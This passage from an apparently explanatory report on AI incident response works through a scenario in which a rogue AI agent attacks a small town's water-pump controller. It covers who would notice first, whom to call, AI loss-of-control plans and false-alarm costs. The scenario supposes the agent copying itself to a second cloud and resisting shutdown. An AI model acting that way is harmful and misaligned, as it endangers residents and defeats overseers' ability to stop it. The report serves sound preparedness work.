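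The town might never hear from the host. Cloud hosts' published terms provide for contacting the customer, not the target, and the host has the same trouble as the lab finding out who owns the controller. The host could give the address and the times to WaterISAC, but the town isn't a member, so WaterISAC would also have to look for a contact, perhaps through the rural water association.

### If the utility notices first

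Without monitoring, nobody at the utility would see failed logins at 2 a.m. Some small utilities are starting to get that monitoring. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes the Water Watch Center, which the rural water association and a group of volunteer hackers launched in August. The center pays security firms to give small utilities free intrusion detection.

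A town without this service would find out only after the pump stopped. An alarm on the water tower might wake an operator; otherwise, as in Braham, somebody would discover the problem on Monday morning. The operator could then protect the town without knowing who was attacking it. Braham drew on its water tower while crews took manual control of the pump, and water was flowing normally again within a couple of hours.

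Stopping the agent is harder for the utility. EPA's *Cyber Incident Reporting Process* (2025) lists contacts for water utilities: the FBI for the investigation, CISA for technical help, and an EPA team that utilities can email to coordinate the agencies. It sensibly encourages utilities to report before they have all the facts. EPA's earlier guidance (2024) adds the local police, WaterISAC, state intelligence centers and the utility's insurer. Neither list includes the cloud host or the lab, the two outside companies that could stop the agent that morning. To reach the host, someone has to get the attacking IP address from the utility's router, look up which host it belongs to and write to that host's abuse desk. A small utility's router may not have kept the address.

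The EPA sheet and CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page list different phone numbers for CISA. Both may reach the same desk, but an operator should check before an emergency.

The operator should also call WaterISAC to protect other towns. WaterISAC asks the utility's permission before using a report in its bulletins, and the operator can save time by giving that permission during the first call.

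| Who notices first | When the agent stops | When the town secures its controller |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 3 a.m. Saturday, on OpenAI's timetable for its own tests | Soon after 5 a.m. Saturday (a guess), or Tuesday if the lab is as slow to call as Anthropic |
| Cloud host | 4 a.m. Saturday (a guess), or Monday morning if the host waits for its customer | Possibly never |
| Utility | Perhaps nine days later, the time OpenAI took to recognize its own agents | Monday morning, if the operators work as fast as Braham's |

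### What exercises and emergency plans offer

CISA has rehearsed AI incidents twice. The first exercise took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, with AI, cloud and security companies, including OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The second exercise tested a draft of CISA's playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

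CISA's page on the series lists what the exercises were meant to explore, such as companies' response procedures and opportunities to share information. It doesn't report how long messages took or which contacts failed. The invented town would not have been an obvious participant, because it uses no AI and the agent belongs to someone else. In a cheap third exercise, a lab could call ten small utilities on a Saturday night, with their managers' consent, and time how long it takes to get through.

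Recent plans for losing control of an AI system mostly address larger emergencies than this one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which excludes an agent that the lab can stop by canceling a key. It recommends automatic circuit breakers, installed beforehand, for accidental loss of control. For an AI that deliberately resists, it recommends escalating steps, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks or even power. It doesn't cover detecting and verifying an incident, which would take up most of the night in the water case.

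The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* addresses the town's problem more directly. It summarizes a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, and warns that organizations have response plans but may never have tested their communication channels under realistic conditions. It also warns that confusion over who is in charge wastes critical time, and recommends defined leadership roles and emergency powers with explicit thresholds for their use.

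The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would supply part of that authority. According to TechTarget, it would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in some circumstances. Such an order would help if a lab refused to act. On the invented Saturday, however, the lab, the host and the pump company can each stop the agent without an order, and waiting for one would only delay them.

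### Changing one condition at a time

**The agent copies itself to a second cloud.** The host can no longer stop the agent, because suspending one machine leaves the copy running at a company that knows nothing about the case. The lab can still stop both copies if they use the pump company's key. If the agent has found another customer's key, the lab has to search for the copy, which could take days, as OpenAI's search for its own models did. Unplugging the controller protects the town from any number of copies. Gruetzemacher warns against lifting containment before removing the threat, since dormant copies may start again. The warning should therefore ask the operator to leave the controller unplugged until a second call, and give a time for that call.

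**If the warning is a hoax,** a caller claims to be from the lab and tells the operator to shut down the treatment plant. The operator may fail to verify the call, and the damage then depends on what the caller asked for. Shutting the plant leaves the town with only the water in its tower, while unplugging the controller and running the pump by hand loses the operator a night's sleep. Whatever the request, the operator should hang up and call a number already posted on the wall, much as reactor operators check aircraft warnings with the NRC. It also helps to know the person who answers, and Lawler now advises utilities to get to know the FBI's regional staff beforehand.

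A forger could also try to get an innocent customer's machines suspended by writing to the cloud host and accusing the customer of attacking a water plant. This forgery is easier to catch, because the host can look for the alleged logins in its own traffic records.

**The lab is abroad.** If a Chinese lab notices first, it is mid-afternoon in Beijing and someone may be at work, but they are unlikely to know how to reach a small American town. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The lab would therefore probably tell its own authorities first. The warning would then have to pass between governments, probably most quickly through the national computer emergency response teams, which already exchange warnings.

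If the town notices first, US officials may have no practical way to make a foreign lab act on a Saturday, so the company hosting the machine matters more. If that company is American, it can suspend the machine whatever the lab does. If the machine is in a third country, the town can rely only on unplugging its own controller.

### Too many warnings or too few

If a lab calls a town about every suspicious login, most of the calls will be false alarms, but if it waits for proof, it may call after the pump has stopped. To weigh these two mistakes with invented numbers, suppose monitors at labs and cloud hosts flag 1,000 cases a year in which an agent seems to be probing a water utility, and ten are real. Each false alarm costs a town $200 for an operator's night call-out, and a warning about a real attack prevents the damage half the time.

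If the companies pass on every flag, the towns spend $198,000 on 990 false alarms and avoid the damage from five attacks. Suppose staff instead check each flag for half an hour, and dismiss nine in ten false alarms but also two of the ten real attacks. The towns then spend $19,800 on false alarms and avoid the damage from four attacks. Passing on everything therefore prevents one more attack a year for an extra $178,200, which is worthwhile only if an average attack does more damage than that. An outage of a couple of hours, like Braham's, probably costs less, but a flood or contaminated water could cost much more.

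People also stop responding after too many false alarms. If unchecked warnings succeeded only 30% of the time instead of 50%, they would prevent three attacks, fewer than checked warnings would, and checking would be better however much damage an attack did. Town operators are unlikely to grow this weary, because 1,000 warnings a year spread over 50,000 water systems come to one per system every 50 years. But the duty desk at CISA or WaterISAC might receive all 1,000, or nearly three a night, and its staff might stop taking them seriously.

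Experienced staff sometimes dismiss real attacks. Nextgov/FCW reported in July 2026 that people had twice dismissed an intrusion into a Department of Homeland Security network as a false positive before anyone confirmed the breach. A desk that can't settle a case within half an hour should therefore pass it on and ask the recipient to take a small precaution.

The cost of false alarms depends heavily on what a lab asks a town to do. With checking, unplugging controllers costs the towns about $5,000 in false alarms for each attack prevented. If labs instead asked for a treatment plant shutdown with every warning, at a hypothetical cost of $20,000 each time, false alarms would cost $495,000 for each attack prevented. A lab should ask for a shutdown only when it has evidence that the agent has got into the controls. The operator should make the decision, because it knows how much water is in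 the tower.
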